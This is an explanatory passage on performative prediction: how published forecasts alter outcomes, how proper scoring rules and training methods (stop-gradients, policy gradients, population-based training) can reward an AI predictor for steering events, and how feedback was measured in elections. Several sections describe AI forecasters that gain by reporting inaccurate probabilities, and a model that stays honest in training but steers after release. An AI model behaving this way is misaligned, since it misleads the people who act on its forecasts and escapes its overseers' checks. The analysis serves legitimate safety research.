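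A forecaster may also gain by changing which action someone takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers a person who asks for the chance of success under each of two actions, then takes the one with the higher forecast. Suppose the true chances are 50% and 25%, and the forecast doesn't alter either. An honest forecaster is scored on the 50% action and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead says 20% for that action and truthfully says 25% for the other, the person takes the other, and the expected score improves to about 0.19.

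In this example, the person's chance of success has halved, but nobody can detect the false forecast from the outcomes, because nobody tried the action it described. Anyone who checked the published forecasts against the results would find the forecaster perfectly accurate. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent such incentives, because an honest forecast of a hard-to-predict event may score worse than a slightly wrong forecast of an easy one.

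### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an optimal report can differ from the fixed point even when there is only one. A short proof starts with a response in which every forecast comes true exactly, f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, and an extreme one scores higher than one in the middle. Flattening the response very slightly leaves only the middle forecast accurate. The extreme forecast becomes slightly wrong, but its score also changes only slightly, so it still scores higher than the middle one.

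They also prove that this is the usual case. If the response is a smooth curve drawn at random from a suitably broad distribution, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, such a report can be a fixed point only if the curve's slope there is zero or the report is 1/2.

The error is limited, however. If the slope of f is always between −L and L, the optimal Brier report for a yes-or-no event differs from the actual chance by at most L times the report's distance from 1/2, and so by at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. If L is below 1, the distance between the report and the fixed point is at most that score's limit divided by 1 − L.

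Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits with linear responses. For slopes up to 1/2, the largest errors matched the limits under both scores. For steeper slopes, the errors shrank because the outcome follows the forecast more closely and reports can't go beyond 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the worst case is a nearly fair coin with a slope of about 1/2, where the predictor scores best by reporting 1 and the event happens about 75% of the time.

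Their yes-or-no simulations covered only slopes from 0 to 1. They left out negative slopes for simplicity, because whether the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 then depends on where the fixed point is. The coin formulas cover negative slopes too, for the Brier score. Across all values of μ and b that keep the probabilities valid, the error is at most 7 percentage points under negative feedback and 25 under positive feedback.

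As L approaches 1, the bound on the distance to the fixed point becomes useless. Suppose the event's probability rises in a straight line from 0.024 at a forecast of 0 to 0.8 at a forecast of 0.8, then stays at 0.8. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A forecast of 0 has the best expected score, 0.024. It is nearly accurate, but it lowers the event's probability to 2.4%, from the 80% it would have under the accurate forecast.

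A predictor has more ways to steer when its forecast covers more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored with the Brier score, using response functions that were linear but otherwise random. They generated 1,000 of these functions and stopped the 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. Across the other 948, the average error, or straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7 gives an error of about this size.

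A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. The responses were randomly generated, so these results show that substantial errors are easy to produce, but not how often they would occur with real audiences.

The error correlated only moderately with the strength of the feedback (0.31), and more strongly with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). The coin behaves similarly while its optimal report is below certainty, because the gain from steering grows with the square of μ. A forecaster facing an evenly balanced event gains little from a small push in either direction, even if the audience reacts to every forecast.

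## A bank-run forecast with several self-confirming answers

The coin in the previous section had only one accurate forecast. When an event has several accurate forecasts, a forecaster can change the outcome by choosing which of them to publish, while remaining accurate.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his invented example, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton's definition is narrower than that of a fixed point, which is any forecast that is accurate once published. A forecast that the sun will rise is a fixed point, but it isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy because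 people's reactions to it don't make the sun rise.

Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because it left Black workers few other ways into industrial jobs. As evidence, he said that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He gave no figures, and those industries may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if exclusion with strikebreaking and admission without it could each sustain itself.

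### Three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues turn the bank run into a response function. A newspaper publishes an AI system's probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers take it into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once published. Differentiating f gives the slope b = −4.5p² + 4.8p − 0.035, which is 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. Feedback is positive except for forecasts below 1%, where f is almost flat.

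Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and uses full retraining, so that each new forecast is the share of banks that suffered a run after the previous forecast. If the first forecast is 0.5, the next three fall to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and the forecast reaches 0.116 after ten rounds. If the first forecast is 0.7, the next three rise to 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and the forecast reaches 0.880 after ten rounds.

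Every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. A fixed point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would reproduce itself, but a small error there grows by about 22% each round. Moving the forecast only part of the way to the outcome doesn't change the basins, because the forecast still never crosses 0.6.

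Two newspapers that began with forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 would therefore see very different outcomes at their banks, and both would have excellent forecasting records. Merton described the same trap when he wrote that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right, which perpetuates a "reign of error". He concluded that people can break the circle only by abandoning the original belief. In this example, the newspaper has to lower its forecast from 0.9 to below 0.6, because if it stops at 0.7 and resumes retraining, the forecast returns to 0.9.

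### Why this requires steep positive feedback

The average slope of f between two fixed points is 1, so the slope must exceed 1 somewhere between them unless f lies on the diagonal the whole way. For the bank, the slope exceeds 1 between forecasts of 0.30 and 0.77 and peaks at about 1.245.

A slope above 1 is necessary for several fixed points but doesn't guarantee them. Suppose there is a 4% chance that depositors never hear the forecast, in which case the risk of a run is 10%. The response function becomes 0.96f(p) + 0.004. Its slope still reaches 1.195, but this small change removes the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9, so the damaging forecast is no longer self-confirming and retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting point.

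Negative feedback, however steep, allows only one fixed point for a single yes-or-no forecast. A central bank might create such feedback by lending more to a bank when its forecast risk of a run is higher. Merton called a forecast that negates itself a "suicidal prophecy".

With more than one forecast, negative effects can combine into a positive one. Suppose two payment systems compete to become the standard, and a higher forecast for either reduces the other's chances. Raising the first system's forecast then lowers the second's chances, and lowering the second's forecast to match raises the first's chances. If these effects are strong enough, a forecast that the first system will succeed and the second will fail can be self-confirming, and so can the reverse.

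### The best-scoring forecast

If a forecaster understands f and wants the best expected Brier score, its forecast doesn't depend on a starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues don't work out what such a forecaster would publish about the bank, so the figures below are newly calculated from their function. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
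| 0.1 (accurate) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 0.6 (accurate) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.9 (accurate) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 0.03 (best near the low end) | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 1 (best overall) | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same score, because a 10% event and a 90% event are equally predictable. The forecaster can score better near each end by exaggerating, as with the coin, and this breaks the tie. Announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely, while ruling it out leaves a risk of 8.1%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore that a run is certain. It scores only 0.024 better than the best forecast near the low end, but raises the chance of a run from about 8% to about 95%.

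The scoring rule doesn't reward bank failures as such. If the response were the mirror image, 1 − f(1 − p), the best forecast would be 0 and the bank would survive 94.6% of the time. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score gives a similar result to the original, with a best forecast of about 0.97 and a 94% chance of a run.

A predictor that takes f into account and improves its expected score in small steps might not find the best forecast, but it would still have a different tipping point from retraining. Its forecasts move toward 0.03 if they start below about 0.52, and toward 1 if they start above that. Starting from 0.55, full retraining therefore ends with a 10% risk of a run, while this gradual steering ends with a 94.6% risk.

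### Predictable outcomes and good outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between others is never the best. For a yes-or-no event, the best fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest, as in the tie between 0.1 and 0.9.

In the bank example, a forecaster who says 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16 if there is a run and 0.36 if there isn't. When the chance of a run is 0.6, the average is 0.24. If the chance were 0.9, the same forecast would average 0.18, and the accurate forecast of 0.9 would do better, at 0.09. Under any proper score, moving the chance in one of the two directions leaves a fixed forecast's average score the same or better, and switching to the accurate forecast then improves it further.

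Under a score that treats both outcomes alike, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, the fixed point furthest from 1/2 gives the best expected score. The score doesn't include depositors' losses, so if the bank's safe fixed point were 0.15 instead of 0.1, an honest forecaster choosing between the lowest and highest fixed points would expect to score better by publishing 0.9.

The scoring rule could add a penalty of 1 to the usual Brier penalty whenever a run happens. The score would still be strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't affect the outcome can't affect the extra penalty either. The average total penalty would be 0.19 for an accurate forecast of 0.1 and 0.99 for an accurate forecast of 0.9. A forecaster minimizing its penalty would therefore choose 0.1, which makes a run unlikely.

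But someone then has to decide which outcomes deserve a penalty. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. They point out that asking the oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, which oracles were meant to avoid. They would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own predictions. Retraining already selects among self-confirming forecasts by starting point rather than score, but this helps the bank only if the first forecast is below 0.6.

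### Armstrong's perverse donor

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper containing the profit-forecast example, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks you to predict the donation. The donor then gives £1 less than you predict, but never less than zero, so the only accurate prediction is £0 and you get nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, and in both cases the amount on the original cheque makes no difference.

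This depends on a slope of exactly 1. Suppose the donor moves only a share b of the way from £1,000,000 to your prediction, then subtracts £1. The accurate prediction is then £1,000,000 minus £1/(1 − b). That is £2 below the original amount if b is 0.5, £100 below if b is 0.99, and only 40p below if b is −1.5. A small subtraction moves the accurate prediction a long way only when positive feedback is very strong, with b close to 1.

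Armstrong himself calls the donor implausible. He expects that in practice self-confirming predictions are usually close to what would have happened anyway, and that the exceptions, notably in politics, tend to be situations that could already have gone several ways. Merton's bank is a less reassuring example because it was flourishing before the rumour, although any bank is vulnerable if enough depositors want their money at once.

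Armstrong worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI system for next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company, which confirms the prediction. If it answers $10 million, the owner may put everything into the one risky project that could earn that much, and the project may succeed. Armstrong also imagines a profit figure whose digits encode advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces that profit.

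These cases also need steep positive feedback, but not necessarily near the usual forecasts. If forecasts of zero, $100,000 and $10 million would all come true, the slope must average 1 between each neighbouring pair. It could be close to zero around $100,000 and very steep further out. An owner who measured the feedback only for ordinary forecasts would find it weak and have no warning that the extreme forecasts would also come true.

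A commenter objected that a simple predictor trained on past sequences couldn't find such forecasts, because those sequences contain no examples of them. Armstrong replied that it might learn to find them gradually, starting with the small effects that ordinary predictions have on people. But a predictor that only moves its forecast toward the last outcome stays in the basin of attraction where it started, unless chance or a large error moves it out. To reach a distant fixed point, it would usually have to search for forecasts that come true or score well.

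### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that predicts everything and learns from its errors. An intern worries that several predictions could each come true and that the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its output toward what it has observed, so it may cycle without settling on one prediction. An economist compares it to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing events that others consider unlikely, but the story doesn't show that any of the three is right.

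The intern and the mathematician could both be right, about different questions. For a single yes-or-no forecast, the intern's worry requires a slope above 1 somewhere. The mathematician's circles arise under full retraining if negative feedback is steep or the response jumps. The economist's worry doesn't depend on the slope, because it is about traders who can affect events by means other than the forecast.

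In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) offered a prize for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong if it has no special awareness of itself. He argued that it would model itself like any other object. It wouldn't have its prediction until it finished computing it, so it couldn't check during the computation whether announcing the prediction would make it true.

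Commenters disputed this. Evan Hubinger argued that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Lukas Finnveden distinguished training on fixed past data, where predictions can't affect the outcomes used to score them, from training on outcomes that follow the machine's predictions. He expected the second kind to select for self-confirming predictions. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, added that the machine might notice that its predictions always seem to come true, and so in effect believe that f(p) = p for every question. But such a prediction comes true only if people respond strongly enough.

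In the same discussion, Demski described a person who often does what the machine predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, and the machine learns the pattern and reinforces it. This doesn't happen if the machine publishes probabilities and the person follows them a fixed share of the time. Suppose someone would cycle to work on 60% of days without a forecast, but on 30% of days follows the forecast, cycling with the published probability p. The overall chance of cycling is then f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, and the only fixed point is 0.6, the original habit. But if the machine names only the more likely choice, and the person obeys on those 30% of days, cycling rises to 72%. Naming a single choice makes the response jump when the forecast crosses 50%, which publishing the probability would avoid.

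Vanessa Kosoy proposed a model in which the machine assigns probability p to outcome A, then announces A with probability p and B otherwise. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. The machine wrongly treats its announcements as having no effect. Kosoy showed that it eventually always predicts B, the prediction that more reliably comes true, although it never searches for self-confirming predictions.

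In this model the true chance of A is 0.99p, so b is 0.99 and the only fixed point is zero. The machine learns from the whole record, like the farmers who average all past prices, so its predicted chance of A shrinks on average roughly in proportion to t^(−0.01), where t is the number of rounds. It would take about 10^100 rounds to shrink by a factor of ten. Over any realistic period, chance events early in the record largely determine the machine's predictions, much as they would if every forecast were a fixed point.

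## Training methods that do and do not reward steering

The commenters on the Predict-O-Matic disagreed about whether ordinary training would produce a machine that looks for self-confirming predictions. The answer depends on the training method as well as the scoring rule. Two developers who use the same proper score can give their predictors different incentives if only one of their training methods rewards a forecast's effect on the outcome.

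For the biased coin with μ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a forecast of p makes the chance of heads f(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p. The accurate forecast is 0.643, but 0.75 has the best expected Brier score.

### Logged outcomes and live outcomes

Suppose the developers publish 0.643 for a long time, record the flips, and train a new predictor on the record. This is *supervised learning* on logged outcomes, which adjusts forecasts to fit events that have already happened. The new predictor's outputs cannot change those flips, and 0.643 scores better on them than 0.75, so training favours the accurate forecast.

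Now suppose the developers use *reinforcement learning*, which tries out different outputs and makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. The predictor publishes a different forecast each day, and its reward is the negative of its Brier score. A forecast of 0.75 now earns more than 0.643, because the reward reflects the more predictable flips that the forecast causes, so training favours 0.75.

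Training on logged outcomes removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy after release. If the developers had recorded the flips while publishing 50%, heads would have come up 60% of the time. A new predictor trained on those flips would predict 60%, and publishing that would raise the chance of heads to 63%.

### Two gradients for one score

Most machine learning models improve in small steps that follow a *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as the forecast changes. For a true probability q, the expected Brier score simplifies to

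p² − 2pq + q

If we hold q fixed, the gradient is 2(p − q). If we let q respond to the forecast, each unit of p also changes q by b, which adds b(1 − 2p). Writing f(p) for q gives

ignoring the effect on the outcome: 2(p − f(p))

including the effect on the outcome: 2(p − f(p)) − 2b(p − 1/2)

Treutlein and Hudson call the first version a *stop-gradient*, after a software command that makes a program treat a quantity as constant when computing a gradient. Since lower scores are better, training moves the forecast in the direction opposite to the gradient. The table shows how training moves the coin forecast under each version.

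| Forecast | Chance of heads | Push, ignoring the effect | Push, including the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.630 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| 0.643 | 0.643 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.690 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

The stop-gradient is zero only where p = f(p), so its rest points are the fixed points. The full gradient is zero where the error p − f(p) equals b(p − 1/2), the condition for a performatively optimal forecast between 0 and 1.

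Ordinary gradient training follows the first version even when the forecasts are live. The predictor publishes p, the coin lands, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The software then differentiates (p − y)² with y as a constant, which gives 2(p − y). The average of this gradient over many flips is 2(p − f(p)). The steering term appears only if the software averages the score over the flips before differentiating, because the average also depends on p through the coin's odds.

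This holds for other proper scores too. Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecast p, with higher scores better. Treutlein and Hudson show that the stop-gradient push is G″(p)(f(p) − p), and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the full gradient adds bG′(p). The score therefore affects how fast stop-gradient training moves but not where it can stop. With the logarithmic score, for example, G″(p) is 1/[p(1 − p)], so the push is stronger near 0 and 1.

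Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough stop-gradient steps converge to a fixed point from nearby forecasts if b meets the same condition as in the hog farmers' partial updating. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' proof of convergence requires the response to be weak enough, whatever its direction.

Neither result establishes which fixed point training reaches when there are several. In the bank-run example, that depends on the starting forecast, as it does under retraining. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to having the fixed point depend on the score, because the forecasts are honest and the fixed point isn't selected for a purpose. They add that such an oracle is safer only if its one fixed point is safe, or if a fixed point picked more or less at random probably would be. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

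### When reinforcement learning rewards steering

The *policy gradient*, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples forecasts from the model, records their scores, and raises the probability of those that scored better than average, without differentiating the score with respect to the forecast. If people see each sampled forecast and the score comes from the outcome that follows, the average update follows the full gradient and leads toward a performative optimum. *Q-learning*, which estimates the expected reward of every possible output and then picks the best, also leads toward a performative optimum. Treutlein and Hudson note that its estimates converge to the score of each forecast p against f(p), and the best of these is by definition the performative optimum.

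| Training method | Outcomes logged earlier | Outcomes that follow each published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiate each observed score | Accurate for the logged outcomes | Fixed point |
| Reinforce the best-scoring forecasts | Accurate for the logged outcomes | Performative optimum |

The entries describe where each method leads if it converges. When the answers are already known, the two methods can make the same updates on average, apart from their size. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme that samples one answer from the model's probabilities. The reward is 1 if that answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. The average update is exactly half the update from supervised training on the Brier score.

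A policy gradient can also leave out a forecast's influence on live outcomes if the forecast people see is not the one rewarded. Treutlein and Hudson point to *decoupled approval*, a method that independently samples the action it takes and the action it submits for approval. For a forecaster, this would mean publishing one sampled forecast and scoring another against the outcome. The scored forecast can't have influenced the outcome, so it can score well only by being accurate.

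### Forecasters with no regret

A different standard compares a forecaster with the best adviser it could have had. *Regret* is the gap between that adviser's total score and the forecaster's, and a *no-regret* forecaster's average regret per round shrinks to zero. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues study, the adviser sees each published forecast and knows the event's resulting probability, but not its outcome. The same outcome then determines both scores.

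The adviser's best report is f(p), so under the Brier score the expected regret in each round is (p − f(p))², the squared error of the published forecast. Under mild conditions, a forecaster has no regret exactly when its average error shrinks to zero. For the coin, a forecaster that always publishes 0.643 has no regret, while one that always publishes 0.75 has an expected regret of 0.0056 per round.

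This depends on judging the adviser by the outcomes that the forecaster produced. In 2022, Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues instead defined regret using the outcomes that the adviser's own forecast would have produced. Under that definition the results are reversed, so 0.75 has no regret and 0.643 has a regret of 0.0046 per round.

A no-regret forecaster doesn't have to settle on one forecast. It could alternate indefinitely between announcing a 10% risk of a bank run one week and a 90% risk the next, and have no regret because each forecast is accurate when published.

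### Prediction markets with many small traders

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a simple prediction market. Each trader reports a probability, the market publishes the average weighted by the traders' capital, and the event responds to that published average. Each trader then receives a proper score for their own report. For the Brier score, their condition for a trader with a share w of the capital becomes

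trader's report − actual chance = wb(trader's report − 1/2)

when the report is strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with a tiny share can barely move the odds and does best by being accurate. In the coin example, a single trader who is the whole market reports 0.75. Two equal traders each report 0.682, ten report 0.649, and a hundred report a number within a tenth of a percentage point of 0.643.

A large trader can make the published average inaccurate without misleading the small traders. If one trader holds half the capital and very many others share the rest, the large trader reports a 67.5% chance of heads and the small traders report 64.8%, which is the actual chance. The market publishes 66.2%. Someone who wanted the true odds would do better to use the small traders' reports than the published average, although the odds would change if everyone ignored that average.

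The model assumes that all traders know f and report once, at the same time. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that an equilibrium always exists, and they say repeated trading and private information would complicate the analysis. Making traders small doesn't determine which fixed point the market reaches. In the bank example, if everyone else reports 60%, a small trader does best by reporting 60% too. A market could therefore be in equilibrium even at the fixed point that retraining moves away from.

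### Selection among models can bring steering back

Developers usually train several models with different settings and keep the best, which is itself a kind of training. Suppose every candidate for the coin uses stop-gradients, but one stops training early, when its forecast is 0.70. Its live score is 0.226, better than the accurate candidate's 0.230 (lower is better), so a developer who selects on live scores keeps the inaccurate model. Selecting on flips logged while the accurate forecast was in use would avoid this.

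Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran the early experiments on this problem. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner could do better by changing its future data but its training method doesn't lead it to do so. They tested whether an *outer loop*, a second process that selects among learners, would reveal the incentive, mainly using *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%.

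In their supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance in the next. The averages never change, so b is zero, and steering can reduce error only by reducing the variance.

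Their second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect.

Learners without an outer loop almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Learners trained with population-based training often didn't, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Looking further ahead explains only part of this, because learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round. The researchers suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is therefore receiving the benefit.

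The Q-learning results are evidence for this second explanation. The algorithm had no outer loop and ignored future rewards, yet in 3 of 5 runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A developer therefore can't rule out such behaviour just by setting the algorithm to ignore future rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and drove some users away. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time. It caused less change among less accurate learners, apparently because they couldn't exploit the opportunity to steer users.

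Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment so that another learner gets the benefit of any steering. It brought behavior in both tests close to normal, although one setting with ten learners still produced up to 20% cooperation, and it did not work well in the recommender. All these learners were tiny, and the researchers built the environments so that steering would pay off. The results therefore show that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often it does so in practice.

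### Language models trained to forecast

Recent language-model forecasters are trained by reinforcement learning with a proper score. This training would reward steering if their forecasts were live and could influence outcomes, but most of these models learned from questions whose answers already existed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FutureWorld* that this model's training set contained over 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They also report that Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions.

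*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 forecasting questions and 2,000 resolved ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. For open-ended questions, its reward combined the Brier score with a bonus for a correct answer, which improved accuracy. On live questions, such a bonus would give the model a further reason to make the answer it named come true.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events to search for evidence and report probabilities. At each simulated date, the model could read only articles available by then. Its Brier score on one set of later events improved from 0.731 to 0.626. The paper's analysis of the training algorithm assumes that the model's reports are independent of the outcome, given the evidence. That is true of resolved events but would be false for published forecasts that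 people act on.

FutureWorld is an exception, because its questions are still open when the model answers. Each evening the system collects 500 questions due to resolve the next day, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the Brier reward once the outcomes are known. Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, and accuracy and calibration generally improved. They didn't test whether forecasts affected outcomes, and they describe no audience for the stored forecasts. A typical question is whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range, which a forecast can't change. However, their separate benchmark includes a question about the price of hogs in China, which a widely followed forecast might move.

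Even with an audience, this system might not reward steering. Its algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples four forecasts per question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if one made the event more predictable, the others would benefit too. A new calculation for the Brier score and a linear response shows that subtracting the group average cancels the steering term exactly, and the average update points toward the fixed point. If each forecast had its own audience and outcome, the steering term would remain.

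The calculation assumes that the algorithm only subtracts the average reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Ye and colleagues show that this division can shift the probabilities that training favours, and earlier work they build on found that it can make yes-or-no forecasts overconfident. An exaggerated forecast is therefore not enough to show that a model is steering, because the training algorithm can cause exaggeration even when b is zero.

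None of these language-model experiments varied b. The experiments that put language models in markets with opposite slopes varied the sign of b but did not train the models on the resulting scores. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) comes closer because it trains toy predictors in environments that reward influencing the outcome, but it compares training objectives rather than slopes.

A direct test could train a predictor on the coin separately at slopes of −0.3 and 0.3. At both slopes, the predictor should give the honest report if training ignores its influence, and the best-scoring report if training rewards steering. The two reports are almost 11 percentage points apart at 0.3 but only about 1.4 points apart at −0.3, so steering would be much harder to detect under negative feedback.

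### What a trained model does after release

If a model is trained only on past data, its forecasts may not affect outcomes until after release. Treutlein and Hudson describe this situation as a game between two parts of the model. One part chooses the forecast that best matches the model's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. If each part takes the other's choice as given, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecasting part anticipates how the beliefs will respond, it chooses the performative optimum instead. Past data don't determine which behavior the model learns, because both produce the same forecasts when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

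A more general objection is that gradients show what training rewards, but a capable model may end up with a different goal, such as a high score over its whole record. It might then accept a worse score on today's question to make next month's questions easier, even though no update rewarded that trade. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge the general problem that, on new questions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training encouraged.

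One reply is that stop-gradient training penalises the trade whenever the model makes it. Training pushes the coin forecast down from 0.75, no matter how much the model would gain later. On historical data, influencing outcomes brings no advantage, so the model gets no practice at it. The ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests are consistent with this reply, since they did not make a profitable trade between rounds.

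But those learners were too simple to plan, and the reply covers only what a model does during training. A model that forecast honestly on resolved questions and steered only after release would receive the same updates as one that stayed honest. A model that has already learned to steer may also keep doing so after the reward is removed. In the toy experiments of *Joint Scoring Rules*, predictors that had learned to influence outcomes unlearned it more slowly and less fully when the researchers only removed the incentive than when they made predictors compete for accuracy.

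## Feedback measured in elections, hospitals, search rankings and traffic

Experimenters can set b in a laboratory market, but in the field researchers have to measure it. The two most important values are 1, above which full retraining diverges, and about 1/2, where a predictor scored by the Brier rule can start to gain by forecasting a probability of 0 or 1. The most direct way to measure b would be to publish different forecasts at random for similar events and compare the outcomes. Field studies mostly measure only one link in the chain from forecast to outcome, such as whether a forecast makes people less willing to vote, so estimating b from them takes further assumptions.

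### Elections

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper on election predictions described both positive and negative feedback. Voters may move toward the candidate who is ahead in the forecast (a *bandwagon effect*) or toward the one who is behind (an *underdog effect*). Simon argued that a pollster can allow for either reaction and still be right.

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if pollsters forecast an even split, and each point added to that forecast changes the vote by b points. If b is 0.5, a published forecast of 52% produces a vote of 53%, and the forecast that matches its own result is 54%. If b is −1.5, a forecast of 52% produces a vote of 49%, so the predicted winner loses. The accurate forecast is then 50.8%, and a pollster who allows for the reaction still names the right winner.

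Researchers disagree about whether bandwagon or underdog effects are the norm. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to results from districts that have already voted. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace bandwagon effects to mental shortcuts and underdog effects to concerns about fairness, so both could occur in the same electorate. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls.

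Forecasts can also change who votes. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran two experiments on forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5% on average. Others saw the same projection expressed as an 87% chance of winning, which made the race look much less close, and they expected 64.6% of the vote.

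In the second experiment, 1,171 people played a five-round game. In each round they belonged to one of two teams and saw a randomly chosen forecast of their team's chances. Voting cost $1 and supposedly helped the team, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell as the forecast moved away from even odds, by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast was 20 points from even and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

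These figures measure turnout, not b. If supporters of both sides stay home equally often, the winner doesn't change and b is zero. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind. They still suspect an imbalance in real elections, because probabilities in the first experiment raised people's certainty more when their candidate was ahead, and because the American websites that published such forecasts in 2016 had mostly left-leaning audiences.

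A new calculation estimates the effect of this imbalance in an even race where 60% of each side's supporters would normally vote. The uncertainty about the result is the same as in the first experiment, where a 55% vote share meant an 87% chance of winning. If a published forecast gives one side a 70% chance and lowers turnout by 3.4 points among that side's supporters only, its vote share falls to about 48.5% and its chance of winning to about 37%. The forecast rose by 20 points and the chance fell by 13, so b is about −0.64. If only a tenth of those supporters see the forecast and react, b is about −0.06.

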